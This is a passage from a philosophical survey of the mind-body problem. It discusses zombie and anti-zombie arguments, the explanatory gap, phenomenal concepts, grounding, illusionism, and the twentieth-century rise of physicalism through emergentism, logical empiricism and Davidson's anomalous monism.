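Chalmers replies that people are *acquainted* with their experiences just by having them. This avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't explain how a person could compare today's hunger with yesterday's if neither feeling affected the comparison. Imagining instead a double whose experience differs by only one shade doesn't obviously help either. If the shade could differ without any physical difference, it wouldn't affect what the double remembered or said.

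A dualist who thinks that feelings have effects can reject Kirk's first step. On that view, the zombie's arm would move in the same way as the woman's, but there would be a gap among its causes in place of her hunger. Such gaps do not seem contradictory. However, this view implies that causal closure is false of our world. So Kirk's argument is more effective against a dualist who accepts causal closure than against the claim that zombies are conceivable at all.

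### Does conceivability show possibility?

Loar and Papineau accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, because they identify the feeling of hunger with a physical property. Loar asks why two concepts that are independent in our minds must pick out two different properties in the world.

The comparison with water helps Loar and Papineau less than it seems to. In the water case, a possible world, Twin Earth, matches what we conceive. But if zombies are conceivable and Loar and Papineau are right, no possible world matches our conception of them. The link between physical facts and consciousness would then be what Chalmers calls a *strong necessity*, and he holds that there are none.

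Uncontroversial examples are hard to find. One candidate is a God who exists in every possible world, although nobody could prove this a priori. Reasoning alone could not then rule out a godless world, even though no such world would be possible. Another is the view that the laws of our world are the only possible ones, so that there could not even be a different property that obeyed different laws. Chalmers rejects both views and says that neither would help materialists even if it were true, since a necessary link can hold between two different things, as necessitation dualists believe.

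Materialists can reply that an identity is not a link of that kind. This answers the comparison with God and laws well, but it leaves them with a necessary truth unlike the familiar ones. They need to explain why our concepts of experience behave so differently from our concept of water, and they usually appeal to how those concepts work.

Mathematics provides another possible counterexample. If there are mathematical truths that no reasoner, however good, could prove, their denials are impossible but still conceivable, in the sense that nobody can rule them out. Chalmers doubts that such truths exist. In case they do, he also offers a stricter sense of "conceivable", which requires a coherent imagined situation in which the hypothesis is true. We cannot imagine a situation in which a mathematical truth is false, but he thinks we can imagine one with zombies in it. Some critics say we can't,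 because imagining a zombie means imagining a body, which looks the same with or without consciousness. Chalmers answers that we can imagine an absence, as when we imagine a world with no angels.

Chalmers's positive argument starts from our reasons for talking about possible worlds. We use them to make sense of suppositions, inferences and the contents of beliefs, and this requires a world for every coherent hypothesis. A scientist testing a false theory, for example, needs to reason about what would happen if it were true, even if the actual laws turn out to be the only possible ones. Chalmers sees no need for a second, smaller set of "really" possible worlds. He argues that if possibility were independent of coherence, we would have no reason to deny that there is only one possible world, or that there are 37.

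A materialist can say that we have an independent idea of what is really possible, and that coherence is only a fallible guide to it. Chalmers finds little trace of this idea outside philosophy. Even if he is right, this may show only that it would be hard to know what is possible. It doesn't follow that coherence settles what is possible.

### Arguments that seem to prove the opposite

Several philosophers have tried to show that something is wrong with Chalmers's argument by using the same kind of reasoning to defend materialism.

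Katalin Balog imagines zombie philosophers who put forward the zombie argument. Materialism is true in their world, so their argument must go wrong somewhere, and she thinks ours must go wrong in the same place. Chalmers replies that the argument relies on the truth of Q, the claim that someone has experiences, which is true when we make it but false when the zombies do. This answer works if he is right about what the zombies' words mean, but Balog thinks their words for experience sometimes differ in meaning from ours, which could make their claims true.

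A second argument, which Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon proposed in different versions, starts from the thought that materialism itself is conceivable:

1. It is conceivable that, necessarily, if P then Q.
2. So it is possible that, necessarily, if P then Q.
3. Whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.
4. So, necessarily, if P then Q, and zombies are impossible.

The third step is a principle of the standard logic of metaphysical necessity, and it holds because the same worlds are possible relative to every possible world. Chalmers denies the first step. If zombies are conceivable, then to conceive that P necessitates Q we would have to conceive that conceivability doesn't imply possibility. He thinks it is a priori that conceivability implies possibility, so the falsity of this principle isn't really conceivable. One could also restrict the principle to claims about what individual worlds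 contain, leaving out claims about what is possible or necessary.

Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, gets around this reply. An *anti-zombie* is a physical duplicate of one of us that has no non-physical properties, lives in a world that has none, and has exactly the same experiences as we do. Frankish argues:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
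3. If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

The third premise is less surprising than it looks. In the anti-zombies' world, the physical facts metaphysically necessitate the experiences. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must necessitate the experiences here too. Frankish asks us to conceive only of a world where experience is nothing extra, not of anything about other possible worlds, and the necessity follows. His argument also needs no exception for Russellian monism, because it would show that the structure of physics is enough for consciousness. He concludes that the two arguments cancel out.

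Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable, and notes that many people find it very hard to imagine that consciousness is a physical process. Anti-zombies do seem harder to imagine than zombies. We have to imagine that a body's experiences are nothing beyond its physical processes, and it is not clear what we would picture. Imagining a body that has experiences isn't enough, because dualists believe in those too. But if "conceivable" just means that reasoning can't rule something out, this difficulty doesn't matter, and the dualist needs an a priori argument that anti-zombies are impossible.

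Richard Brown calls a similar creature a *shombie* but draws a different conclusion from Frankish's stand-off. In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, he says he wants to grant the link between conceivability and possibility. He argues that if shombies are conceivable, zombies are not, even if zombies seem conceivable at first. If Brown is right, a perfect reasoner could deduce the facts about experience a priori from the physical facts.

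Chalmers's principle implies that zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be conceivable, so anyone who accepts it has to choose between them. The dualist has some evidence for choosing zombies, because nobody has found a way to deduce hunger from physics. But this failure doesn't show that anti-zombies are inconceivable unless we already accept the principle, and Loar and Papineau reject it, though they also think that nobody could make the deduction. A materialist can therefore hold, with Brown, that a good enough reasoner could deduce the mental truths from the physical ones, or, with Loar and Papineau, that the physical facts guarantee mental truths that nobody could deduce from them.

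## Whether mental truths must be deducible from physical truths

A chemist can explain why water boils at 100 °C at sea level. H₂O molecules attract one another, and heating makes them move faster. At 100 °C, enough of them break away from their neighbours for bubbles of vapour to form inside the liquid and withstand the air pressure. Anyone who understands this explanation won't still ask why the process is boiling. A neuroscientist can similarly explain how neurons make a person who has not eaten look for food. But we can still ask why the activity of those neurons feels like hunger, rather than like thirst or like nothing at all.

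The American philosopher Joseph Levine named this the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), which compares heat with pain. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes mercury expand and causes sensations of warmth. Once physicists understood how moving molecules do these things, the only thing left to explain was why warmth feels as it does. Levine counts that as part of the problem about experience. The firing of C-fibres likewise explains how an injury makes someone pull away. But our idea of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it feels that way rather than another.

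Explanations may have to stop somewhere, and Levine accepts that the strength of gravity may be a brute fact. But gravity is basic, whereas experience seems to occur only in highly organised things like brains. He finds it odd that a brute fact should first appear there, and he takes materialism to imply that it wouldn't.

He also argued that it is hard to tell which mental states are identical to which physical states unless we can explain why the physical states feel as they do. Suppose that AgRP activity always accompanies hunger in people, and that a different state, X, plays the same role in octopuses. Hunger might be AgRP activity, or it might be the broader property of having either AgRP activity or X. All the evidence from people fits both hypotheses, and an octopus can't tell us how it feels. If we could explain why AgRP activity feels like hunger, we would know which of its features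 matter and could look for them in the octopus.

Kripke had argued that pain is not a brain process. Levine claimed only that we could not understand how it could be one, and he did not conclude that materialism is false. He found a gap in our explanations, which may or may not reflect a gap in the world. According to *Reductive explanation and the ‘explanatory gap’*, Jackson in 1982 and Chalmers took such a gap to justify dualism, while Levine and Colin McGinn denied that dualism follows. Levine may have become less sympathetic to materialism since. Closer To Truth's *Levine’s Explanatory Gap* reports that his later work has moved towards strong emergentism, the view that experience is something new that arises from organised matter.

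### Could a perfect reasoner deduce the truths about water?

A priori materialists, such as Dennett, Lewis and the later Jackson, think that a perfect reasoner could deduce the mental truths from the physical ones. A posteriori materialists, such as Loar and Papineau, deny this. Their position is easier to defend if truths about water can't be deduced from physical truths either, because nobody thinks truths about water threaten materialism.

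Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that truths about water, life and other natural phenomena follow a priori from four kinds of information:

- the complete physical truth, including the basic laws;
- the statement that there is nothing further;
- a "you are here" marker, which gives the reasoner's identity and the current time;
- the complete truth about everybody's experiences.

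A perfect reasoner could use these truths to work out the shape, mass, composition and movements of every large object, and how each one looks and tastes. That seems to be all anyone needs to tell whether something is water.

The reasoner does not need a definition of "water". Chalmers and Jackson illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true and justified. Readers still judge that Smith doesn't have knowledge. They reach this verdict by reasoning alone, even though philosophers have tried and failed for decades to define knowledge.

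Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued in 1999 that even truths about everyday events, such as water boiling, can't be deduced from physical truths. Suppose a woman who doesn't know that water is made of molecules is given a complete theory of physics and a particle-level description of some boiling H₂O. On their view, she can't deduce that it is boiling, because for all she knows she lives on a planet like Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes is XYZ and "boiling" names a different process. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she only needs to know that the description applies to her own surroundings, and can then deduce the rest.

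Block and Stalnaker also imagined "ghost heat", a non-physical substance that does everything molecular motion does. The physical truth alone doesn't rule out ghost heat, so one can't deduce from it that heat is just molecular motion. Adding the statement that there is nothing further excludes ghost heat.

Polger, in *H2O, 'Water', and Transparent Reduction*, sides with Block and Stalnaker. He points out that nobody has ever fully reduced water to physics, and that even if Chalmers and Jackson have described one way to explain water, they haven't shown that every good explanation must work that way. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* questions a step in the deduction itself. Anyone making the deduction has to know something like "if H₂O is the clear, drinkable liquid around here, then water is H₂O", and the paper argues that Chalmers and Jackson can't account for this knowledge without making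 their claim trivial.

Chalmers and Jackson seem to have the stronger argument about water, because it is hard to name an experiment that their reasoner would still need to do. But Polger is right that this doesn't show that materialists need such a deduction for everything.

### Jackson's argument from water

A posteriori materialists like to compare hunger with water, since "water is H₂O" is also necessary without being knowable by reasoning alone. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Jackson argued that this comparison actually supports the a priori materialist. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

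1. "H₂O covers most of the planet" guarantees that water covers most of the planet, but nobody could deduce the second statement from the first alone.
2. The reasoner is missing the information that H₂O is the watery stuff around here, meaning the stuff that fills the lakes, falls as rain and so on.
3. Anyone who understands the word "water" can then deduce that water covers most of the planet.
4. If materialism is true, the complete physical truth already settles which stuff is the watery stuff around here.
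5. So anyone who knew the complete physical truth could deduce that water covers most of the planet.
6. If materialism is true, the same holds for mental truths. The deduction fails only when we have left out some of the physical facts.

Chalmers and Jackson agree that if materialism is true, a perfect reasoner could deduce the mental truths from the physical truths. Chalmers thinks no such deduction is possible and so rejects materialism, while Jackson, who became a materialist, concludes that the deduction must be possible.

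The argument is weakest in moving from water to the mind. Something is watery partly because of how it looks and tastes, so Chalmers and Jackson list truths about experience in addition to physical truths. They accept that the physical truths probably won't yield the truths about water unless they also yield the truths about how water appears to people. So the water example shows at most that truths about water follow from physical truths and truths about experience together. It can't show that truths about experience follow from physical truths.

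An a posteriori materialist can add that "hunger" doesn't work like "water". We pick out water by a description of what it does and how it appears, which the physical facts can satisfy. We seem to pick out the feeling of hunger directly, by having it. If so, step 2 has no counterpart for hunger. This is a good reply to Jackson, but the materialist still has to explain why hunger is an exception.

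### Explaining the gap by how we think

A posteriori materialists often answer that the gap comes from the special concepts we use to think about our own experiences, so that materialism predicts the gap. Stoljar named this approach the phenomenal concept strategy. Loar's version appeals to recognitional concepts. John Perry and others compare phenomenal concepts to "now", the comparison with the time of day that Chalmers rejects.

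Papineau proposed a "quotational" account of how we think about experiences in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002). We can mention a word by putting the word itself between quotation marks. Similarly, on his account, we think about an experience with a term of the form "the experience: —", and fill the blank with the experience itself or an imagined copy. When the woman in the kitchen thinks about how her hunger feels, her present hunger is part of the thought. The next day, after breakfast, she can fill the blank by imagining the hunger.

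Suppose her hunger is the activity of certain neurons. She can think of that activity in two ways, by using a scientific term or by putting her hunger in the blank. Thinking the scientific thought doesn't make her feel or imagine hunger, so the thought will seem to her to leave the feeling out. But it leaves the feeling out only in that sense, and may still be about it, just as one can talk about a word without quoting it. She also can't deduce one thought from the other, because someone who has never been hungry has nothing to put in the blank.

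In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, Papineau goes further and holds that the impression of a gap comes entirely from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true. If he is right, materialists need to explain why this conviction persists even in people who have good evidence against it, rather than supply a missing explanation.

### Chalmers's master argument

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no account of this kind can succeed, whatever its details. He thinks a materialist needs the special concepts to do two jobs. They must explain why we find a gap, and scientists must be able, at least in principle, to explain in physical terms why people have them. He argues that no concepts could meet both requirements:

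1. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack the special concepts, or we can't.
2. If we can, then nobody can deduce from the physical facts that people have these concepts. The concepts then have an explanatory gap of their own.
3. If we can't, then the zombies we conceive of have the concepts too.
4. But zombies don't have knowledge like ours about experience.
5. So if zombies have the concepts, the concepts don't explain how we come to have that knowledge or the gap that goes with it.
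6. So either scientists can't explain the concepts physically, or the concepts don't explain the gap.

Chalmers assumes here only that zombies are conceivable, which a posteriori materialists usually accept, and not that they are possible. He supports step 4 by imagining the zombie double of Mary, the scientist who grows up without seeing colours. On leaving her room, Zombie Mary learns to sort red things together, and she may learn that she is in "this state" now. But she has no conscious experience, so she has nothing else to learn.

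Balog rejects step 4 because she thinks a zombie's word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states and so applies truly. She also describes imaginary "Yogis", conscious people who can recognise some of their brain states directly even though those states have no feel. Zombies might recognise their own states in the same way. Chalmers replies that a Yogi who enters a new brain state learns only something trivial, roughly that this sort of state is this sort of state, whereas Mary learns something substantial. He also imagines zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in any sense beyond what their brains do. It seems to him that the zombie who says no would be right.

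Papineau's view seems to let a materialist accept step 2 without being troubled by it. A materialist who identifies hunger with a physical state can also identify having the concept of hunger with being in a more complicated physical state. If the impression of a gap comes only from our dualist conviction, a second gap of the same sort is no worse than the first. Chalmers calls accepting a gap here the most reasonable reaction for an a posteriori materialist. But he thinks it makes the strategy useless in argument, because someone who already accepts unexplained identities doesn't need the strategy, and someone who rejects them won't accept one about concepts.

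Chalmers sets a very high standard for explaining our knowledge, however. He requires phenomenal concepts to explain, among other things, why our beliefs about experience are true. An explanation that met this standard would imply that we have experiences, so it would close the gap rather than explain why it exists. Many materialists aim only to show that creatures with brains like ours would be unable to deduce truths about their experiences from physics even if materialism were true. Chalmers concedes that physical facts may well explain why our beliefs about physics and our beliefs about experience are disconnected in this way, and that zombies would have the same disconnection. But he answers that dualists argue from what we know about experience, not merely from how our beliefs are connected. The master argument therefore shows that phenomenal concepts can't refute dualism, but, as Chalmers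 accepts, it doesn't refute a posteriori materialism.

### Are there gaps in chemistry too?

In *The Ground Between the Gaps*, Jonathan Schaffer (2017) tries to remove the contrast between hunger and water by arguing that water involves an explanatory gap too. He holds that there is a gap even between two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, suitably bonded, and the H₂O molecule they make up.

Some philosophers, called nihilists about composition, think that atoms never make up anything. They believe in atoms arranged like molecules or tables, but not in molecules or tables as further things. Most people find this hard to believe, but it isn't contradictory, and an image of the atoms would look the same whether or not they made up a molecule. Even if the atoms do make up something, reasoning alone doesn't settle what it is like. In Newton's physics, a molecule's mass is the sum of its atoms'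 masses, so two hydrogen atoms of about 1 unit each and an oxygen atom of about 16 make a water molecule of about 18. But in special relativity masses don't simply add up, so we couldn't know Newton's rule by reasoning alone.

Schaffer concludes that we always need extra principles to get from more basic facts to less basic ones. These principles link grounds to what they ground, as laws of nature link causes to effects. He thinks that if we need them for molecules, needing them for hunger is no objection to materialism.

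Chalmers and Jackson had already suggested including rules such as the one for masses in the complete physical truth. A reasoner could then deduce the molecule's mass, but not that there is a molecule at all. Rabin (2019) responds to this remaining problem in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*. Even if a perfect reasoner couldn't deduce from physics that there are koalas, the reasoner could deduce that there are particles arranged koala-wise. It still seems impossible to deduce that any particles are arranged "consciousness-wise". So experience has a gap that koalas and water don't, and this is the gap that worried Levine.

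Rabin also objects to Schaffer's account of necessity. Schaffer accepts that zombies are logically possible but calls them metaphysically impossible because they would break our grounding principles. Rabin thinks Schaffer uses "logically possible" for what other philosophers call "metaphysically possible". If so, Schaffer's principles differ from Chalmers's psychophysical laws mainly in name. Whether Rabin is right depends on whether one may define metaphysical necessity as Schaffer does. Either way, appealing to Schaffer's principles can't reassure anyone who doubts that the physical facts alone are enough for hunger.

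The Blog of the APA paper on grounding raises a related difficulty. An identity theorist can reply that there is no connection between the brain state and hunger to explain, but a materialist who says only that the brain state grounds hunger is talking about two facts and can't give that reply. The paper concludes that this materialist must either accept the gap or go back to identifying hunger with something physical or defining it in physical terms, which grounding was supposed to make unnecessary.

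In *Type-R physicalism*, Moorfoot (2024) proposes a more radical change, on which the woman's physical state grounds her hunger by chance. The same state could have produced no feeling, so zombies are possible. But when the feeling does occur, it occurs in virtue of the physical state and therefore counts as physical. Materialists could then accept that whatever we can conceive is possible, and they wouldn't need to deduce mental truths from physical truths or explain why no such deduction exists.

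Moorfoot's view has consequences that are hard to accept. He does not say how likely a person is to feel anything, but he allows that the chances might be even. If they were, and each person's case were independent, about half of all people would feel nothing. Even if the chance were 99 per cent, about 80 million of the world's 8 billion people would be zombies. Two people in exactly the same physical state in our own world could differ in whether they felt anything, which dualists like Chalmers deny. Moorfoot argues that materialism does not require supervenience, but he rejects even the lawful supervenience that both sides in the older dispute accepted.

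### Illusionism

Levine thought that a materialist could escape his problem only by denying or dissolving the intuition behind it, which would mean taking a harder line about the feel of experience than many materialists were willing to take. Frankish and Dennett take that line. Illusionists, as Frankish calls them, think that experiences don't have the features that create the problem. They think the brain keeps track of its own states in a simplified way, which makes our hunger seem to have a simple, private quality that no physical description could capture. Dennett compared consciousness to a computer's display, where a user can drag a file to a folder although the machine contains nothing like a folder.

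On this view the woman in the kitchen really is hungry. She is short of energy, she wants to eat, and she dislikes the state she is in. She lacks any further quality that scientists would have to deduce from her neurons. They need only explain why she is so sure she has one, which is a question about what brains do. Illusionism is therefore the most thorough kind of a priori materialism, since everything mental that remains is the kind of thing a perfect reasoner might be able to deduce from physics.

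The main objection to illusionism is that illusions are themselves experiences. A straight stick in water isn't bent, but there is still a way it looks. Likewise, the objector says, if it seems to the woman that she has an awful feeling in her stomach, then she has an awful feeling. Illusionists reply that this misunderstands what they mean by "seems". They mean only that her brain represents her hunger as having a special quality and disposes her to believe and say that it does. They say this requires no further feeling, just as a person can believe there is a ghost when there isn't one.

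The reply makes illusionism consistent but not easy to believe. People are usually more certain that hunger feels like something than of any theory about the brain. Illusionists answer that a convincing illusion would produce this certainty, so we can't use it as evidence against them. A critic can say that this reasoning would justify denying almost anything. But the critic's evidence is introspection, and the two sides disagree about whether introspection can be wrong about something as basic as whether hunger feels like anything.

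## Why opinion moved during the twentieth century

Illusionists would rather deny that hunger has a special feel than give up materialism, a preference that would have been unusual a century ago. In the 1920s some biologists still believed in vital forces, many philosophers thought that physical objects were constructions out of experiences, and emergentism, intended as a middle position between materialism and dualism, was at its most popular. By the end of the 1960s materialism was the dominant view of the mind among English-speaking philosophers. Historians disagree about how much of the change was due to science and how much to philosophical fashion.

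### The British emergentists

G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergent" in 1875 for an idea of John Stuart Mill's, which Samuel Alexander, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Broad made popular in the 1920s. They held that everything consists of the same material particles, but that new properties appear when particles combine in certain ways. Broad contrasted this view with mechanism, on which each particle obeys one elementary law however complicated the thing it belongs to. He granted that mechanism would give the world an appealing "unity and tidiness", but thought there might be new types of law at the level of chemistry, life or mind. He also warned that biologists who took the mechanistic ideal too seriously had already distorted awkward facts.

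An emergentist could accept that any two physically identical people in our world feel equally hungry. Hunger would then supervene on the physical by natural law, as Chalmers also thinks. But on the usual reading, emergent properties also bring new forces. A person's hunger would move particles in their brain in ways nobody could predict from the particles' ordinary interactions. That contradicts causal closure, so evidence about chemistry and living bodies could count against emergentism.

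Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that scientific evidence defeated British emergentism, though he found no philosophical mistake in the view. C. D. Broad's major book came out in 1925, just before quantum mechanics transformed physics. In 1927 Walter Heitler and Fritz London used the new theory to calculate how two hydrogen atoms bond. On McLaughlin's account, quantum mechanics and the advances it made possible, including molecular biology, left no reason to posit special chemical or vital forces.

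Hilbert and Sartenaer reject this history in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*. They found no text from the period that presents quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and several that present it as support. The South African statesman and philosopher Jan Smuts told a scientific congress in 1931 that the new physics made the world look holistic. Niels Bohr, whose model of the atom McLaughlin cites, wrote in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as an elementary fact that nobody can explain.

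Hilbert and Sartenaer think philosophical criticism caused emergentism's decline. In 1926 Stephen Pepper argued that emergentism becomes materialism if emergent properties really depend on their physical basis, and dualism if they are really independent of it. Critics also complained that the emergentists refused to explain anything. Alexander recommended accepting emergent qualities with "natural piety", and Morgan told readers to bow their heads. The logical empiricists rejected this attitude because they wanted a unified science free of untestable metaphysics.

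Their evidence about what people thought in the 1930s is good, and it explains why emergentism lost its standing then. They also note that emergentism revived in the 1960s and 1970s, as logical empiricism declined, although nobody had changed their mind about quantum mechanics. McLaughlin's explanation still helps explain why Broad's favourite examples, which came from chemistry, became less convincing. After quantum mechanics, it was much harder to argue that a chemical bond needs a basic force of its own.

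### Physicalism as a thesis about language

The word "physicalism" came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who shaped logical empiricism. Otto Neurath introduced it in 1931, hoping to clear away traditional philosophy, which he thought supported reactionary politics. Crawford explains in *The Myth of Logical Behaviourism and the Origins of the Identity Theory* that physicalism was a thesis about the language of science. Neurath and Rudolf Carnap held that the language of physics is the only known one in which every scientist can check every claim. Carnap regarded the mind-body problem as a pseudo-problem and insisted that the thesis "has nothing to do with any such theses as monism, dualism or parallelism".

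In the textbook story, the positivists were logical behaviourists. They supposedly thought that "Paul has a toothache" means that Paul is disposed to groan, hold his jaw and visit a dentist, and that anyone can see this by thinking about what the words mean. The identity theorists then realised that scientists had to discover what a toothache is, as they discovered what lightning is.

Crawford calls this story a myth. When Carl Hempel translated the sentence about Paul's toothache in 1935, he included Paul's blood pressure, his digestion and processes in his nervous system. Nobody could learn about those by thinking about the word "toothache". In 1933 Carnap wrote to Herbert Feigl that the sentence "N. has a visual image of a house" was equivalent to a sentence about an electrochemical condition in N.'s body, but only given the laws of nature. By "translation" he meant a reliable match between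 sentences, which scientists would often have to establish by experiment. By 1938 he was also distinguishing anger from angry movements, which he treated as effects of the anger. Philosophers of the 1960s used the same distinction as an objection to behaviourism.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle fits the textbook description better. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949) he analysed the ordinary meanings of mental words in terms of behaviour. But he described the behaviour in mental terms, and he agreed that physics and physiology alone could not describe what people think and intend.

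The identity theorists drew on both traditions. U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart had studied at Oxford and accepted a roughly Rylean account of beliefs and wants, so they identified only sensations with brain processes. Feigl had come out of the Vienna Circle and defended an identity theory in print by 1950, six years before Place. In 1963 Carnap said that he shared Feigl's identity theory in a sense, but he thought the choice between one language and two was a practical matter, whereas Feigl, Place and Smart thought they were disagreeing with dualists about a fact.

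Crawford concludes that the real change in the 1950s was that philosophers stopped regarding the mind-body problem as a pseudo-problem. He makes a strong case from the positivists' own words, and it undermines the idea that philosophers adopted brain-based accounts of the mind because they had refuted a theory about the meanings of words. But it doesn't explain why so many of them gave a materialist answer once they took the question seriously again.

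### Papineau's explanation

Papineau (2001), in *The Rise of Physicalism*, draws the same contrast between the positivists' interest in method and today's claim about what everything consists of. He thinks that the change followed changes in scientific opinion about what can move matter. He tells the history in four stages in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

1. In the early seventeenth century, mechanical philosophers thought that only the impact of one piece of matter could change the motion of another. Leibniz saw that this left no room for Descartes's immaterial mind to move the body.
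2. Newton's physics allowed forces that act without contact and put no limit on how many kinds there are. Early Newtonians happily included mental and vital forces among them.
3. From the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists accepted the conservation of energy. Mental and vital forces could still exist, but they had to obey strict laws, since a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. The phrase "nervous energy" survives from this period, when many people thought that the mind stores energy and releases it in action.
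4. In the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that needed anything beyond the forces that also act outside living bodies. By about 1950 only a minority of scientists still believed in special vital or mental forces.

On this account, no single experiment refuted vitalism, but it declined gradually as scientists explained more of life without a vital force. The discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953, for example, suggested how ordinary chemistry could account for heredity.

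Papineau points out that arguments for materialism began to appear when his explanation would predict. In 1958 Feigl appealed openly to causal closure, as did Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam. Papineau thinks that Smart in 1959, Lewis in 1966, David Armstrong in 1968 and Davidson in 1970 relied on it without saying so. None of their arguments would work if some arm movements had only non-physical causes.

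The dates also fit Bohr's public treatment of life as inexplicable in 1933, which suggests that closure was not yet a settled view. But the first stage shows that closure could not have produced materialism by itself. Leibniz concluded that minds don't move bodies, yet he remained a dualist, holding that God had arranged for the two to run in step. Huxley, the epiphenomenalist, drew a similar lesson in the nineteenth century. Philosophers also had to find it incredible that feelings do nothing, and they needed a way to say that a sensation is a brain process without claiming that the two terms mean the same thing. Feigl, Place and Smart provided one.

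Showing that Smart's argument needs closure does not show that physiology persuaded him, and he wrote mainly about simplicity. In the early 1930s, before most of the physiology that Papineau has in mind, Carnap and Hempel already expected descriptions of the nervous system to replace talk of toothache and excitement, because they believed in the unity of science. A blog post, *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism*, praises Papineau's paper but calls its history occasionally speculative and asks whether historians have confirmed it.

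### Fashion and politics

Some explanations of the change are social. Hilbert and Sartenaer say that between the 1930s and the 1960s a philosopher with emergentist sympathies risked mockery and a marginal career. They add that after National Socialism, holism and similar doctrines were also politically suspect. Vocabulary may have had some influence too. Papineau observes that "naturalism" is a term of approval among philosophers, and that few of them like to call themselves non-naturalists.

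Social pressure probably explains part of emergentism's isolation, because its critics were openly scornful. It explains the rise of materialism less well. When the logical empiricists were most influential, they held that materialism and dualism were equally empty, and materialism as a claim about what exists won its following as their authority faded. Papineau's explanation accounts for why this happened in the 1950s rather than the 1920s, which an appeal to fashion cannot do. Fashion may still have affected how quickly the view spread and how carefully people examined it.

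### Where supervenience came from

The idea of supervenience came from ethics. G. E. Moore argued in 1922 that if a thing has intrinsic value, anything exactly like it must have the same value to the same degree. R. M. Hare used the word for a similar idea in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He argued that we can't call St Francis a good man and say that somebody else might have been in the same circumstances and behaved in exactly the same way, but not have been a good man.

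According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Pepper had used "supervenient" in 1926 for changes that give rise to emergent properties, but Davidson took the word from Hare. This history helps to explain why supervenience later proved too weak to define materialism. Moore thought that goodness depends on a thing's natural properties but is not a natural property. A dualist could say much the same about hunger, that it depends on physical properties but is not a physical property. In 1970 Davidson wanted dependence without reduction, and supervenience offered it.

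### Davidson's anomalous monism

"Mental Events", the paper in which Davidson applied the word to the mind, defends a position he called anomalous monism. Every mental event is a physical event (monism), but no strict laws govern the mental as such ("anomalous" here means "not under a law"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, or are effects of them.
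2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two events, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. There are no strict laws that mention mental events as mental.
4. So a strict law must cover each such mental event under some other description.
5. Only physics promises a complete system of strict laws.
6. So each of these mental events has a physical description, which makes it a physical event.

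Davidson's argument is surprising because earlier identity theorists expected to find laws connecting kinds of mental state with kinds of brain state. He argued that mental events are physical *because* there are no such laws. For example, people who want bread and believe there is bread in front of them tend to reach for it, but someone might be saving the loaf for guests, and no list of such exceptions ever seems complete.

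Davidson traced this to the role of rationality in what we say about people's thoughts. We work out what someone believes partly by finding beliefs and desires that make sense together, and physicists don't work out the charge of a particle that way. William Child developed the point by arguing that no set of rules captures rationality. Suppose the woman believes that the thing on the counter is a ripe tomato and that all ripe tomatoes are soft, and then finds that it's hard. She should give up one of her beliefs, but logic doesn't tell her which. Yoo notes in *Anomalous Monism* that this doesn't settle the matter, since decision theorists and others have already codified parts of rationality.

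Davidson's argument covers only beliefs, desires and other states with content. He left out pains and tickles, so it applies to the woman's desire to eat but not to how her hunger feels.

The most common objection is that anomalous monism leaves mental properties with no influence. In 1982 Ted Honderich compared them to the properties of pears on a grocer's scale. The pears are green and French, but they make the scale read one pound because of their weight. Similarly, if only physical laws cover the woman's movement, the fact that her brain event is also a desire for bread seems to make no difference. Davidson replied that one event causes another however we describe them, and that "because of this property" belongs to explanations, not to causation. Few critics accepted this, since it seems reasonable to ask which of the pears' properties moved the scale.

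Davidson added weak supervenience to his view to describe how mental properties depend on physical ones. Kim objected that no form of supervenience gave Davidson what he needed. The weak form allows a person's physical double in another possible world to have different thoughts or none, so it hardly makes the mental depend on the physical. The strong form rules this out, but if combining physical properties with "not" and "and" always yields another physical property, it implies that some physical conditions guarantee mental ones. A statement such as "Anyone in this physical state wants bread" would then hold without exception, and it looks like the kind of law that Davidson said could not exist.

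Child replied that the physical state in question might be so specific that it occurs only once. A law has to be general enough for scientists to confirm it from several cases, so a connection with a single instance would not be a law. This reply seems to save Davidson from contradiction. But if it is right, supervenience doesn't tell us much about how the mind depends on the brain, and Yoo reaches the same conclusion.

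### After Davidson

Non-reductive materialists had other starting points too. Melnyk traces contemporary physicalism to Jerry Fodor's 1974 paper on the special sciences and a 1975 paper by Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson. He stresses how much the doctrine had changed since antiquity, when Lucretius thought that sweet things consist of smooth, round atoms and bitter things of hooked ones, so that tastes were arrangements of matter. Most physicalists after Fodor accepted that psychology deals with properties that match no single physical property, and looked for a looser connection between the mental and the physical. Supervenience seemed to be one, and by the 1980s Kim, Lewis and others were distinguishing its varieties and using it to define materialism.

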